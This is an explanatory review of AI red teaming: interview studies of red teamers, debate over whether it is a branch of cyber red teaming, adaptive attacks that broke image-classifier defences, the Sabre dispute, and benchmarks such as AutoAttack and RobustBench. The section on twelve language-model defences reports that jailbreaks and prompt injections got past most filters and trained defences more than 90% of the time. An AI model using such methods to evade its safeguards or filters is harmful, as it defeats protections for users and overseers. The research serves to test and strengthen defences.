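For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red teaming language models. They found 107 suitable people through two websites where researchers share data and code, ranked them by how often others had downloaded, bookmarked or cited their work, and invited 76. Fifteen of the 22 who accepted were doctoral students, and one was in high school.

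All 22 people had a background in computer science. When asked about their expertise, 14 mentioned language models or language processing, seven mentioned safety or security, and four mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Some named more than one area. Of the seven who mentioned safety or security, four mentioned only safety and the other three described themselves as working on security.

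That is a small number, but Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had excluded anyone whose work centred on security exploits, which probably removed many people who had come from security. Companies were also under-represented, since only 3 of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to take part. A study that finds people through published data will mostly find academics, and would be unlikely to reach the psychologist or the weapons specialist on Microsoft's team.

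Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for those that make a model misbehave. The other two, who came from language processing, treated it as detecting offensive or contradictory text. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to academic training. This is plausible for the two from language processing, but only two participants listed reinforcement learning, the field the researchers connect with the search approach. Most of the others probably learned that approach from papers or colleagues.

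None of the 22 participants had worked with anyone outside computer science specifically on red teaming. One pointed out that only a professional can judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate. A red teamer without that expertise may count a useless answer as a success.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters* and reached more people in companies. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked participants to suggest others. The participants' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The group included full-time red teamers, engineers who did the work alongside another job, a product manager and university researchers. Some tested products for particular uses, such as online shopping, school education and psychological therapy.

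Testers' ideas of the job depended partly on where they worked. Those at firms that sell red teaming to other companies described it as imitating hackers to find flaws, much as a security tester would. People inside technology companies put more emphasis on how a system and its users respond. A specialist in risk management compared the work to content moderation. Several people both attacked a system and suggested repairs, jobs that security teams traditionally divide between a red team and a defending "blue team".

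The interviews by Ren and colleagues are good evidence about working conditions. They don't show whether Chinese red teamers come mainly from security or machine learning, because Ren and colleagues list each person's job, type of employer and area of testing, but not what the person studied.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals in security and machine learning. They recruited participants through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni. Nine participants had worked in security and ten in machine learning, so at least seven had worked in both.

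Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to check whether people's backgrounds were linked to their concern about attacks on models. The test gives the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if the two things were unrelated, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real link. The values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about security backgrounds, and 0.101 and 0.056 for the two about machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues concluded that a security background goes with more concern about attacks, and that a machine learning background by itself does not.

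This is weak evidence. Grosse and colleagues ran six such tests, including two on privacy, and the more tests researchers run, the likelier it is that one will pass by chance. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.008, and neither security result meets it. In a group this small, a few answers can also change the outcome. For example, if seven of 12 people had studied security and those seven were the only ones worried about attacks, the test would give a p-value of about 0.001. If one person in each group had answered the other way, the p-value would be about 0.07. The conclusion may still be right, since Grosse and colleagues also found that people who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them.

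In a separate study, Kakkad and colleagues asked 15 students, most of them specialising in security, what they had learned from hacking competitions. Nine mentioned attacks on websites and nine mentioned cryptography, but only one mentioned adversarial machine learning. The students had volunteered for a study aimed at people who like security or hacking competitions, so even keen students had apparently learned very little from the competitions about attacking models.

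### What these samples cannot show

None of these studies can show how many people changed field, because they mostly recorded what people knew or did at the time. Someone who knows both security and machine learning may have moved in either direction or studied both from the start. A doctoral student in her first research job has had little time to change field. To count moves, researchers would need career records for a representative sample of the people doing this work.

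Nobody has a list of everyone who tests AI systems, so a random sample is impossible. The researchers contacted people who were visible online, belonged to particular groups or knew earlier participants, and those people decided whether to reply. People who are interested in the subject or free to talk about their work are more likely to agree.

Sample size would be a problem even without this bias. Three of Alvarado Garcia's 22 participants, about 14%, named security as an area of expertise. Even if the 22 had been a random sample of all such practitioners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. They were not a random sample, and the study left out work on exploits, so the figure is very weak evidence about the whole occupation. Interviewers usually want to learn how people think about their work. A small sample can be enough for that, and they stop when new interviews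 add few new ideas.

### Ninety-nine AI papers and sixty-nine cyber papers

Published work offers another way to compare the two groups. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, draw on an earlier review, by several of the same researchers, of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. The review recorded which stages of a security test each paper mentioned. The stages include:

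1. Pre-engagement, in which the testers and the system's owner agree on goals, limits and rules.
2. Scanning, in which the testers find out which computers, services and programs they can reach.
3. Vulnerability analysis, in which they work out which weaknesses an attacker could use.
4. Exploitation, in which they use those weaknesses to get in. The review counted attacks on ordinary software separately from attacks on AI components.

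All 99 AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, while none of the 69 cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or an attack on ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the two groups work mostly separately and that each lacks the other's strengths.

The contrast may exaggerate the difference in practice, because it is better evidence of what researchers write about than of what all red teams do. If the reviewers classified papers by what the testers attacked, the AI papers would mention attacks on AI by definition. An academic who tests a model on her own computer has no owner to negotiate with and no network to scan, so she would have good reason to leave those stages out. Papers also reveal little about company teams that don't publish. Microsoft's AI red team does attack ordinary software, as it did when it found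 the flaw in a product's old video program.

### Whether AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming. An AI product is a model surrounded by ordinary software, and attackers will use whichever part is easiest to break. A red team is meant to imitate a real attacker, so it has to test both. They also argue that extending existing security practice is quicker and cheaper than starting again. Cyber red teams already have rules of engagement, profiles of real attackers and well-maintained tools, and they have adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices.

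In Ren's interviews, a red teamer at an outsourcing firm said that managers ordered his team to stop its attacks because they wanted the blue team to win. This would have been harder if the two sides had agreed on goals and limits in advance.

Sinha and colleagues accept that security testers have a lot to learn about AI models, which fail in ways that are hard to predict or explain and have many flaws with no known fix. But they point out that security staff already deal with some flaws they can't fully fix, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors. Staff reduce the damage by adding layers of protection and making attacks harder.

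Others argue that the work needs skills from outside security. In *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI*, Bajema (2024) writes that the most advanced models need a range of strategies, "not just a tool recycled from cybersecurity". In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) draw on cybersecurity but want teams with mixed skills to study how models, users and their surroundings affect one another. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* summarises a report that calls for the public to take part.

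These critics' argument is strongest when there is no attacker. One of Alvarado Garcia's participants described asking a model whether using a phone for a long time would harm their eyesight. In English, the model replied that it would inevitably ruin their vision, and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it told them not to worry and to keep using the phone. Microsoft's testers looked for this kind of harm when they posed as grieving users. Sinha and colleagues answer that even if AI systems are a different kind of thing from software, their vulnerabilities are not, because attackers don't distinguish between them. That answer applies to a stolen database, but not to a cruel reply to an innocent question, because no attacker is involved.

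Sinha and colleagues advise cyber red teams to consult psychologists, chemists or virologists when a test covers harms that those specialists understand, so the two sides disagree mainly about who should lead the work and whose procedures to follow. Sinha's position is stronger for AI agents, which can read a malicious message and then use ordinary software to act on it, than for chatbots that people turn to for advice or comfort.

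Researchers could test this by giving the same AI products, and the same amount of time, to security testers with some training in machine learning, to machine learning researchers with some training in security, and to mixed teams that also include specialists such as psychologists. They could then compare what each group found with the failures that later came up in real use. If Sinha and colleagues are right, the trained security testers should find most of the serious failures, and many of those failures should involve ordinary software as well as the model. If their critics are right, the security testers should miss serious harms that the mixed teams find, especially harms to people using the product as intended.

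## Adversarial evaluation: attacking a defence before trusting it

When an attack fails, testers from either field have to decide whether the defence worked or the attack was poor. Security researchers try to settle this with an adaptive attack, and machine learning researchers now expect one from anyone who proposes a defence against adversarial examples.

### The steps, tried on a simple defence

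A program might tell stop signs from speed limit signs by multiplying each pixel of a photograph by a weight, adding up the results and answering "stop" if the total is above zero. For one photograph of a stop sign, the total is 2. The designer then adds a defence that multiplies the total by 100 before the program turns it into a probability. The total becomes 200, the probability of "stop" rises to almost 1, and the usual gradient attack stops working on this photograph.

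Anyone checking the defence should begin with the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, asks designers to state it precisely. Here the attacker wants the program to read a stop sign as a speed limit, and may change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. Stating this makes the designer's claim testable, because everyone knows what would refute it. It also restricts the attacker, since fooling the program with a bigger change wouldn't count as breaking the defence.

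The attacker also knows how the defence works, including the multiplication by 100. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again, and it allows the defender a small secret, like a cipher's key. Carlini and colleagues say the defender must be able to replace this secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the program draws afresh for every picture meet both conditions, but a fixed secret number that it adds to every answer fails the second because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

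The attacker then asks why the usual attack failed. That attack follows the slope of the error score. If *m* is the total in favour of the correct answer, the usual error score and its slope are

$$L=\ln(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \frac{dL}{dm}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

When *m* is 2, the slope is about −0.12. When *m* is 200, it is about −10<sup>−87</sup>, which the computer rounds to zero, as it did with the probabilities in defensive distillation. The slope for each pixel is this number multiplied by 100 and by the pixel's weight, so it is zero too. The attack moves each pixel according to the sign of its slope, so it moves nothing. Researchers say the score has saturated. The program's decisions haven't changed, since a positive total is still positive after multiplication by 100.

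Once the attacker knows the cause, they can target the total itself instead of the error score, because the total's slope never vanishes. If the sizes of all the weights add up to 100, moving every pixel by 8/255 against the sign of its weight lowers the original total by about 3.1, from 2 to −1.1. With the defence in place, the same change lowers the total from 200 to about −114. The program answers "speed limit" in both cases, so the defence has added no protection.

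The designer could have discovered this by raising the limit on how much the attack could change each pixel. At a limit of 0.5, half the range from black to white, an attacker can turn every photograph the same flat grey, and no program can do better than guess. With no limit, an attacker can replace the stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign, so a working attack must succeed every time. The usual attack would still have left the photograph unchanged, so its failure couldn't show that the defence worked.

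Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed other warning signs. A one-step attack may do better than an attack with many steps, or a black-box attack may do better than a white-box one. Random changes may fool the model where the gradient attack can't, or raising the limit on the size of the changes may bring no more successes. In each case a more powerful attack does no better than a weaker one, which shouldn't happen. If a defence shows none of these signs, the designer has some reason for confidence but no proof. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy every item.

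### Nine defences at one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied this approach to ICLR 2018. Athalye was at MIT, and his two colleagues came from computer security. They examined all nine accepted papers that claimed protection against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. One described a way to detect adversarial examples, which its designers didn't present as a full defence. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Of those seven, the researchers defeated six completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. They had not selected the papers for weakness, so seven out of nine is a fair measure of how common gradient masking was among that year's defences of this kind.

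They found three causes. Some defences include a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. In thermometer encoding, the program replaces each pixel value with a row of yes-or-no answers, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, and the slope is zero. To get round this, the attackers used the real defence when running the classifier, but calculated the slope as if the awkward step were a smooth one. In the simplest case the defence *g* cleans up a picture and returns something close to the original, so they pretended that it did nothing:

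$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The resulting slope is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many. They called the method backward pass differentiable approximation.

Goodfellow and his co-designers had combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone gave about 50%. Adding thermometer encoding had made the network less robust because the designers trained it against an attack that was too weak to teach it much. Their own results included a warning sign, since a black-box attack, using adversarial examples made on a different model, had cut accuracy to 67%, lower than under the white-box attack.

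Other defences draw random numbers while classifying a picture. One resized each picture at random and added a random border, so a slope calculated for one draw was wrong for the next. The attackers averaged the slope over several draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Here *f<sub>r</sub>* is the classifier with a particular set of random numbers *r*. The designers' strongest attack had left accuracy at 32.8%. The new attack reduced it to 0%, even though the attackers counted a success only if the picture fooled the classifier in ten out of ten trials.

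The remaining defences clean the picture with a long calculation before classifying it, and the slope shrinks to nothing or grows out of control as it is calculated back through all the steps. PixelDefend used a model of what ordinary pictures look like to remove suspicious changes. The attackers reduced its accuracy from 46% to 9% by treating the cleaning as though it did nothing when calculating the slope. The one defence they defeated only partly was a similar one for handwritten digits, where their attack succeeded 45% of the time.

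The two defences that didn't hide their slopes both used adversarial training, and the attackers couldn't reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed. Both groups had made accurate claims because they had tried hard to break their own defences. Madry's group had already run every check on the attackers' list, and its network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other group had tested its network with Carlini and Wagner's attack and claimed only 16% accuracy, against changes half as large.

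### Guidelines, and thirteen more defences

The 2019 guide's nine authors included Carlini and Papernot from security, and Goodfellow and Madry from machine learning. They advised designers who had finished a defence to try as hard as possible to break it. Designers shouldn't rely on an attack they had also used in training, since the network may have learned to resist only that one. They should include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients, and publish their code and trained model so that others can check the results.

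The guide also corrected a misuse of earlier work. Carlini and Wagner had tested some defences against attackers who didn't know a defence was there, to show that some failed even then. Others cited this to justify testing only against such attackers. Carlini and Wagner regretted not having been clearer and asked people to stop citing their work this way.

The guide also gives a reason to search deliberately for failures even when no one is attacking. If a system fails once in a billion uses, a tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so random testing would almost never distinguish this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search may find the failure.

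Designers took up much of this advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr of Stanford, Carlini, Wieland Brendel of Tübingen and Madry reported that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and weakened every one. Twelve of the thirteen groups of designers replied and confirmed the results.

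The team introduced the thirteen as defences whose designers had attempted adaptive tests. Their own case studies are less generous and report no such test in at least three. They also chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. These five, all tested on CIFAR-10, give an idea of the range:

| Defence | Accuracy reported by its designers | Accuracy under the new attack | Fault in the original test |
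|---|---|---|---|
| A network that keeps only its largest internal signals, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | The defence makes gradients useless on purpose |
| Several networks whose answers form an error-correcting code | 57% | Under 5% | Rounding errors spoiled the slope |
| Several networks trained to disagree with one another | 48.4% | 0% | Steps too few and too small |
| Blending each picture with others before classifying it | About 57% | 43.9% | The attack averaged failed results instead of slopes |
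| One adversarially trained detector for each label | 55% | 37% | The objective rewarded useless changes |

The paper on the error-correcting code contained evidence of a problem in its own results. It reported almost 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5, although with ten categories no classifier should do better than 10%. The paper argued that the defence wasn't masking gradients because accuracy fell as the limit on pixel changes grew, but accuracy should have fallen much further. The program took a logarithm and later undid it, which mathematically changes nothing, but the computer's rounding errors ruined the gradients.

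The defence at the bottom of the table uses a detector for each label. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that it would hold, because its designers had built it simply and had written a sensible attack of their own. A picture gets past the defence when the detector for a wrong label gives the highest score. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong labels, but it could make progress by raising every detector's score equally, including the correct one, which left the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong label at a time and tried to raise its detector's score above the rest. Under this attack the defence kept 37% accuracy, less than full adversarial training gives by itself.

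Another of the thirteen defences resembled the stop sign example. Its largest score was close to 0 and the others were around −200, so the probabilities saturated. Dividing the scores by a constant, which had beaten defensive distillation, only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. The classifier compared a picture's internal description with a fixed point for each label and chose the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues ignored the probabilities and altered the picture to move its description directly towards each wrong label's point, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

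They concluded that a designer shouldn't simply copy an attack that worked on an older defence, because for any given attack, someone can build a useless defence that stops it. They also didn't think a program could replace the person designing the attack. AutoAttack, an automated suite of attacks, had been run on four of the same defences and had only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely.

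### Twelve defences for language models

Some of these lessons were lost when researchers turned to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complained that people often tested defences on a fixed list of old jailbreaks or prompt injections, or with a standard search program and little computing time. They judged this worse than the testing done in image research ten years earlier. The paper lists its fourteen authors' employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and HackAPrompt, but not the fields they trained in.

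"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve defences for language models. Three gave the model extra instructions, three trained it on known attacks, four put a filter around it, and two relied on something the attacker supposedly didn't know. The researchers attacked with gradients, reinforcement learning, a program that repeatedly varied and improved its attacks, and people. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best. They also organised a contest with more than 500 participants.

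Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' designers had reported rates near zero. One model trained to resist prompt injection had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but it let through 96% of the new ones. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also measured how much knowledge of a defence helps an attacker. Against one defence that relied on a secret, their search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with its published design.

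The attackers in this study had advantages that real ones may lack. The search program used against the filters received each filter's confidence score, which a customer of a commercial chatbot usually can't see. Nasr and colleagues also used a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Each defence had its own benchmark, so the percentages don't show which of the twelve is best. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, which matters because the programs that usually score such tests can also be fooled.

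People did better than programs here, unlike in image research, where a short program beats any human attacker. On a selected group of cases, the contestants together broke every defence, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time. Because this compares hundreds of people with one program, it is weak evidence of how a single tester would do. But it supports the researchers' view that testing language models is closer to ordinary computer security, where skilled people adapt their attacks to each target.

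### What a small failure rate is worth

In Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview, Carlini described how differently an attacker reads a robust accuracy of 70%. Adversarial training usually gives 50% to 70% against the kind of attack used in training, and he called that good, since it is much better than zero. To an attacker, though, 70% means trying four times and probably succeeding once. If each try fails 70% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in four is

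$$1-0.7^4=1-0.2401\approx 76\%$$

Small success rates also add up, which is why red teams have to repeat their tests. An attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 100 independent tries with probability

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 1% helps a lot if each attempt takes the attacker much time or money, but not much if a program can make 100 attempts in a minute.

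Both calculations assume independence, which often fails. Most image classifiers give the same answer for the same picture every time. If a classifier withstands an attack on 70% of pictures, an attacker who needs one particular picture misread gains nothing by submitting the same altered version four times. The 76% applies to an attacker who can choose four different pictures at random and needs only one of them misread.

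Tramèr and colleagues give an example of each situation. Against the networks trained to disagree, a stronger version of the usual attack left 10% of pictures correctly classified. Three independent runs would have left only 0.1%, but three runs of this attack left 7%, because the surviving pictures were hard for it whatever its starting point. The team needed a different kind of attack to reach 0%. Another of the thirteen defences used so much randomness that it misread unaltered handwritten digits 5% to 10% of the time, and the result changed from one try to the next. An attacker could resubmit the same digit until the defence misread it. At a 10% error rate, at least one mistake in seven tries is more likely than not.

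For language models, a published attack success rate of 1% could mean that every prompt in the test works about once in 100 tries, in which case sending one prompt 100 times gives the 63% chance above. It could also mean that one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do, in which case repeating a randomly chosen prompt leaves the chance at 1%. A tester can find out which is true by sending each prompt several times. Real attackers may do better than either calculation suggests, since they learn from failures, or worse, if the company blocks their accounts after a few attempts.

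### Does security training supply the habit?

Much of this way of testing came from security, so one might expect people trained in that field to test defences properly and others to have to learn how. One might then expect a leading security conference to reject a defence that nobody had seriously tried to break.

In the same interview, Carlini mentioned a defence published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy that took him an hour or two to defeat. He didn't name it, but the description fits Sabre, which the conference accepted for 2024. Sabre filters noise out of a picture before it reaches a classifier. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

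Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found signs of errors in the published results for Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples. Its designers reported about 93% accuracy against changes of 0.5 per pixel, enough to turn every picture grey. On a set of spoken commands, Sabre scored higher under a 20-step attack (95.68%) than with no attack (83.57%). When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and images of the Sabre paper, it identified both problems.

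The cause was one line of code, in which Sabre's designers wrapped its filter in the approximation that Athalye's team invented for defences without a usable slope. The filter already had a usable slope, so the attack followed a poor substitute. When Carlini removed the wrapper, Sabre's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

The designers then changed their code three times, and Carlini broke each version:

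- They added a rounding step, with a function meant to give it a slope, but the slope pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini put the approximation back, this time where it was needed, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture. On handwritten digits it succeeded on only 21%, but simple rounding to black and white, published in 2017, had already done better, at 13%.
- They rounded the picture to eight levels inside the filter, which made the slope zero and the accuracy appear to be 90%. Carlini switched off that line while searching for adversarial examples and switched it back on to test them. Accuracy fell to 0%.
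- They removed the rounding. The usual attack now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size and went the other way. Accuracy fell to 4%.

The hour or two probably refers to the first of these attacks, since the exchange lasted about a month. This is Carlini's account, but he printed the designers' reply to his initial criticisms in full. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each picture. They considered designing a new attack against Sabre outside the scope of their paper and left it for future work. They also objected to using GPT-4 to judge research, and said that the filter removes noise from ordinary inputs as well, which could explain why accuracy rose under attack. Carlini answered that the standard meaning of "adaptive attack" was well established and that their paper had never stated theirs.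 Noise removal might explain the results on spoken commands, but not 93% accuracy on pictures that an attacker could turn plain grey. The designers accepted that no classifier should manage this in theory, but said an attack wouldn't necessarily find such changes.

According to Carlini, this was the second such defence the conference had accepted in two years. Two papers are too few to judge a conference by, and Sabre's acceptance shows how reviewers judged one paper, not what its designers had studied. But other cases also suggest that a background in security did not guarantee a sound defence. Defensive distillation came from security researchers too, and Dawn Song co-wrote the paper on one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's team broke, a method for spotting doctored speech recordings. Her group had tried three adaptive attacks of its own, one of them nearly identical to the attack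 that worked. The defence that Madry's group developed survived, and that group came from machine learning.

Practice at breaking defences seems to matter more than a degree. Carlini told the interviewer that he keeps a long list of past failures in mind and looks for the one a new defence resembles. He also said that, at least until about a year before the interview, papers he had co-written had probably broken more image defences than all other papers combined. He is the only person who worked on all four of the studies from 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025. This makes it hard to separate the effect of security training from the influence of one unusually active researcher and the people he works with.

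### Defenders' objections

Defenders have often said that the strongest attacks need too much computation to worry about. The researchers who proposed the random resizing defence called a stronger attack computationally "impossible", and PixelDefend's designers doubted that anyone had the computing power to calculate the slope through their whole system. Athalye's team defeated both with approximations that needed little computation. They argued that a defence that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes a second. Nasr and colleagues took the same view of a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors. This view is reasonable for a bank or a weapons filter, but less convincing for a spam filter, where making each message cost more could be enough to put spammers out of business.

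Time also limits the people doing the testing. Tramèr and colleagues left out one version of a defence because training it would have taken around ten years of processor time, and stopped attacking the blended pictures early because each run was slow. Athalye's team spent five times longer rebuilding the 2018 defences than attacking them. Designers can reduce the need for rebuilding by publishing their code, and by 2020 all thirteen groups had released theirs or supplied it on request.

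A related objection is that designing a good attack takes a skill that few defence researchers have. Sabre's designers left attacking it to others, and even careful groups missed attacks that experienced people found quickly. Tramèr and colleagues replied that they had needed only well-known tools. This is true but only partly answers the objection, since choosing the right tool was the difficult part. It may be fairer to ask designers to make a serious attempt to break their own defence, publish the attempt and make it easy for others to try. Nasr and colleagues suggest something similar, and add that designers are often in the best position to find a defence's weaknesses because they know it well.

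The attacker in these tests may also be unrealistic, since few criminals have a complete copy of the model they are attacking. The designers of another defence in the 2018 group, which rebuilt each picture from patches of clean pictures, said that it might hold up better against someone who didn't know exactly how it chose the patches. Sabre's designers ruled out attacks that don't use gradients, saying that their threat model covered only attackers who do. Carlini pointed out that anyone who can calculate a gradient can also ignore it, so the attackers in that threat model could have used those attacks too.

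The guide partly accepts this complaint. It says that a team protecting a particular spam filter from people who can't see inside it needs a very different test from a team measuring the worst that could happen to a self-driving car. Nasr and colleagues defeated every filter they tried, but still thought filters worth using because they stop unsophisticated attackers. A company can reasonably install a defence that Nasr's team would break, provided it tells its customers which attackers the defence is meant to stop.

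Designers can try to prove that no change within a given size will alter a model's answer, rather than rely on other people's failed attacks as evidence. Carlini and colleagues observed that such a proof covers only the pictures it was worked out for, not the next picture a user submits. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that one of the main methods typically covers only changes smaller than those people would fail to notice. Adversarial training protects against far larger changes in practice, but it works poorly for large models.

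## Benchmarks: what shared tests gave and where they mislead

An adaptive attack can take a skilled person days, and the result applies to only one defence. Machine learning researchers were used to quicker comparisons on shared benchmarks. To do the same for robustness, they had to standardise the attack as well as the data. If one group lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 3% of its range and another allows 10%, or one uses a one-step attack and another a thousand steps, their scores don't show whose network is harder to fool.

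### How the norm constraint became the standard rule

Carlini and Wagner, both security researchers, did much to settle how far an attacker may alter an image. By Carlini's account, several papers before 2016 never defined what they meant by a "close" image, or measured closeness in odd ways. His paper with Wagner supplied an attack for each of the three common distance measures, and others took those measures as standard, though earlier work had also set mathematical limits. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) reported that most researchers counted a network as robust if it correctly classified a certain share of altered test inputs. The paper found it unclear how this rule applied to vision systems in real use or to models that handle other kinds of data. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar complaint about abstract games in 2018.

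Carlini later regretted discussing only attacks that limit how much an image's pixels change. In 2022 he wrote that he and Wagner could have done more to encourage people to look for better ways to measure the distance between images, which the field still hadn't done very well. For example, moving a photograph one pixel to the left can turn some pixels from black to white, a change far beyond the usual limits, although nobody would notice the difference. A network can score well on the standard test and still fail on the shifted picture.

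### AutoAttack: a strong attack that needs no adjusting

Even after researchers agreed on the limit, they could get a high score by attacking their own network badly. Most of them used projected gradient descent, which requires the tester to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes the network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a package that sets such parameters automatically.

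Its main component, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the limit ε, enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, the first after 22 of 100 steps, it checks whether at least 75% of the recent steps raised the network's error. If not, or if its best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best picture found so far. The search is therefore broad at first and finer later.

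Croce and Hein also replaced the usual error score, because it saturates when a network is very confident. Carlini and Wagner had avoided this by using raw scores, but those still grow or shrink if a designer multiplies them by a constant. The new version divides the constant out:

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}Z_i-Z_y}{Z_{\text{first}}-Z_{\text{third}}}$$

Here *Z<sub>y</sub>* is the raw score of the correct label, and *Z*<sub>first</sub> and *Z*<sub>third</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose a network looks at a handwritten seven and gives "seven" a score of 12, "two" a 4 and "nine" a 2, with the rest lower. The result is (4 − 12)/(12 − 2), or −0.8. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the result is (400 − 1,200)/(1,200 − 200), which is still −0.8. The value becomes positive only when the network gets the picture wrong.

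AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual error score.
2. Auto-PGD with the new score, aimed at each of nine wrong labels.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and may query the network up to 5,000 times for each picture.

Each attack is tried only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed to fool the network, so the final score counts a picture as correct only if the network withstood all four. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, instead averaged over its attacks, which Carlini criticised. If one attack fools a network on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half, the average accuracy is 50%, but someone who tries both attacks succeeds on every picture.

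Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers without adjusting it for individual defences. For all but two classifiers, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense" and didn't claim it was the ultimate attack.

### RobustBench: the scoreboard

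*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the AutoAttack package into a public ranking. In the main table for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attacker can see the whole network and change each pixel by up to 8/255. Designers must publish a paper and share the trained network, and the organisers run AutoAttack on it themselves.

The organisers exclude defences that have no usable gradient, draw random numbers while classifying, or run a long search before producing an output. These exclusions match fairly closely the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. Each such defence needs its own adaptive attack, and the organisers preferred scoring fewer defences reliably to including them all with doubtful scores. They also publish the lowest accuracy that anyone else has achieved against each network, so a good adaptive attack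 can correct a score that was too high.

This selection comes from the paper and from the RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, as it stood in late 2020. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry's group, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| A defence accepted by a leading vision conference in 2019 | 89.16% | 0.28% |
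| A defence accepted by ICLR 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Leader in 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |

The 2021 leader got about 8 of every 100 pictures wrong before any attack, another 26 wrong under attack, and 67 right throughout. The last figure is an upper bound, as usual. By 2025 the best networks got more than 70% right under attack, still well below an undefended network's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

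Progress on the table comes from extra training data as well as better ideas. The leading entries in 2021 were still versions of adversarial training, with additions such as extra training pictures. Two networks of the same size from October 2020, one trained with extra pictures and one without, scored 65.87% and 57.14%. A reader who looks only at the ranks could credit that difference of nearly nine points to a better method rather than to the additional data.

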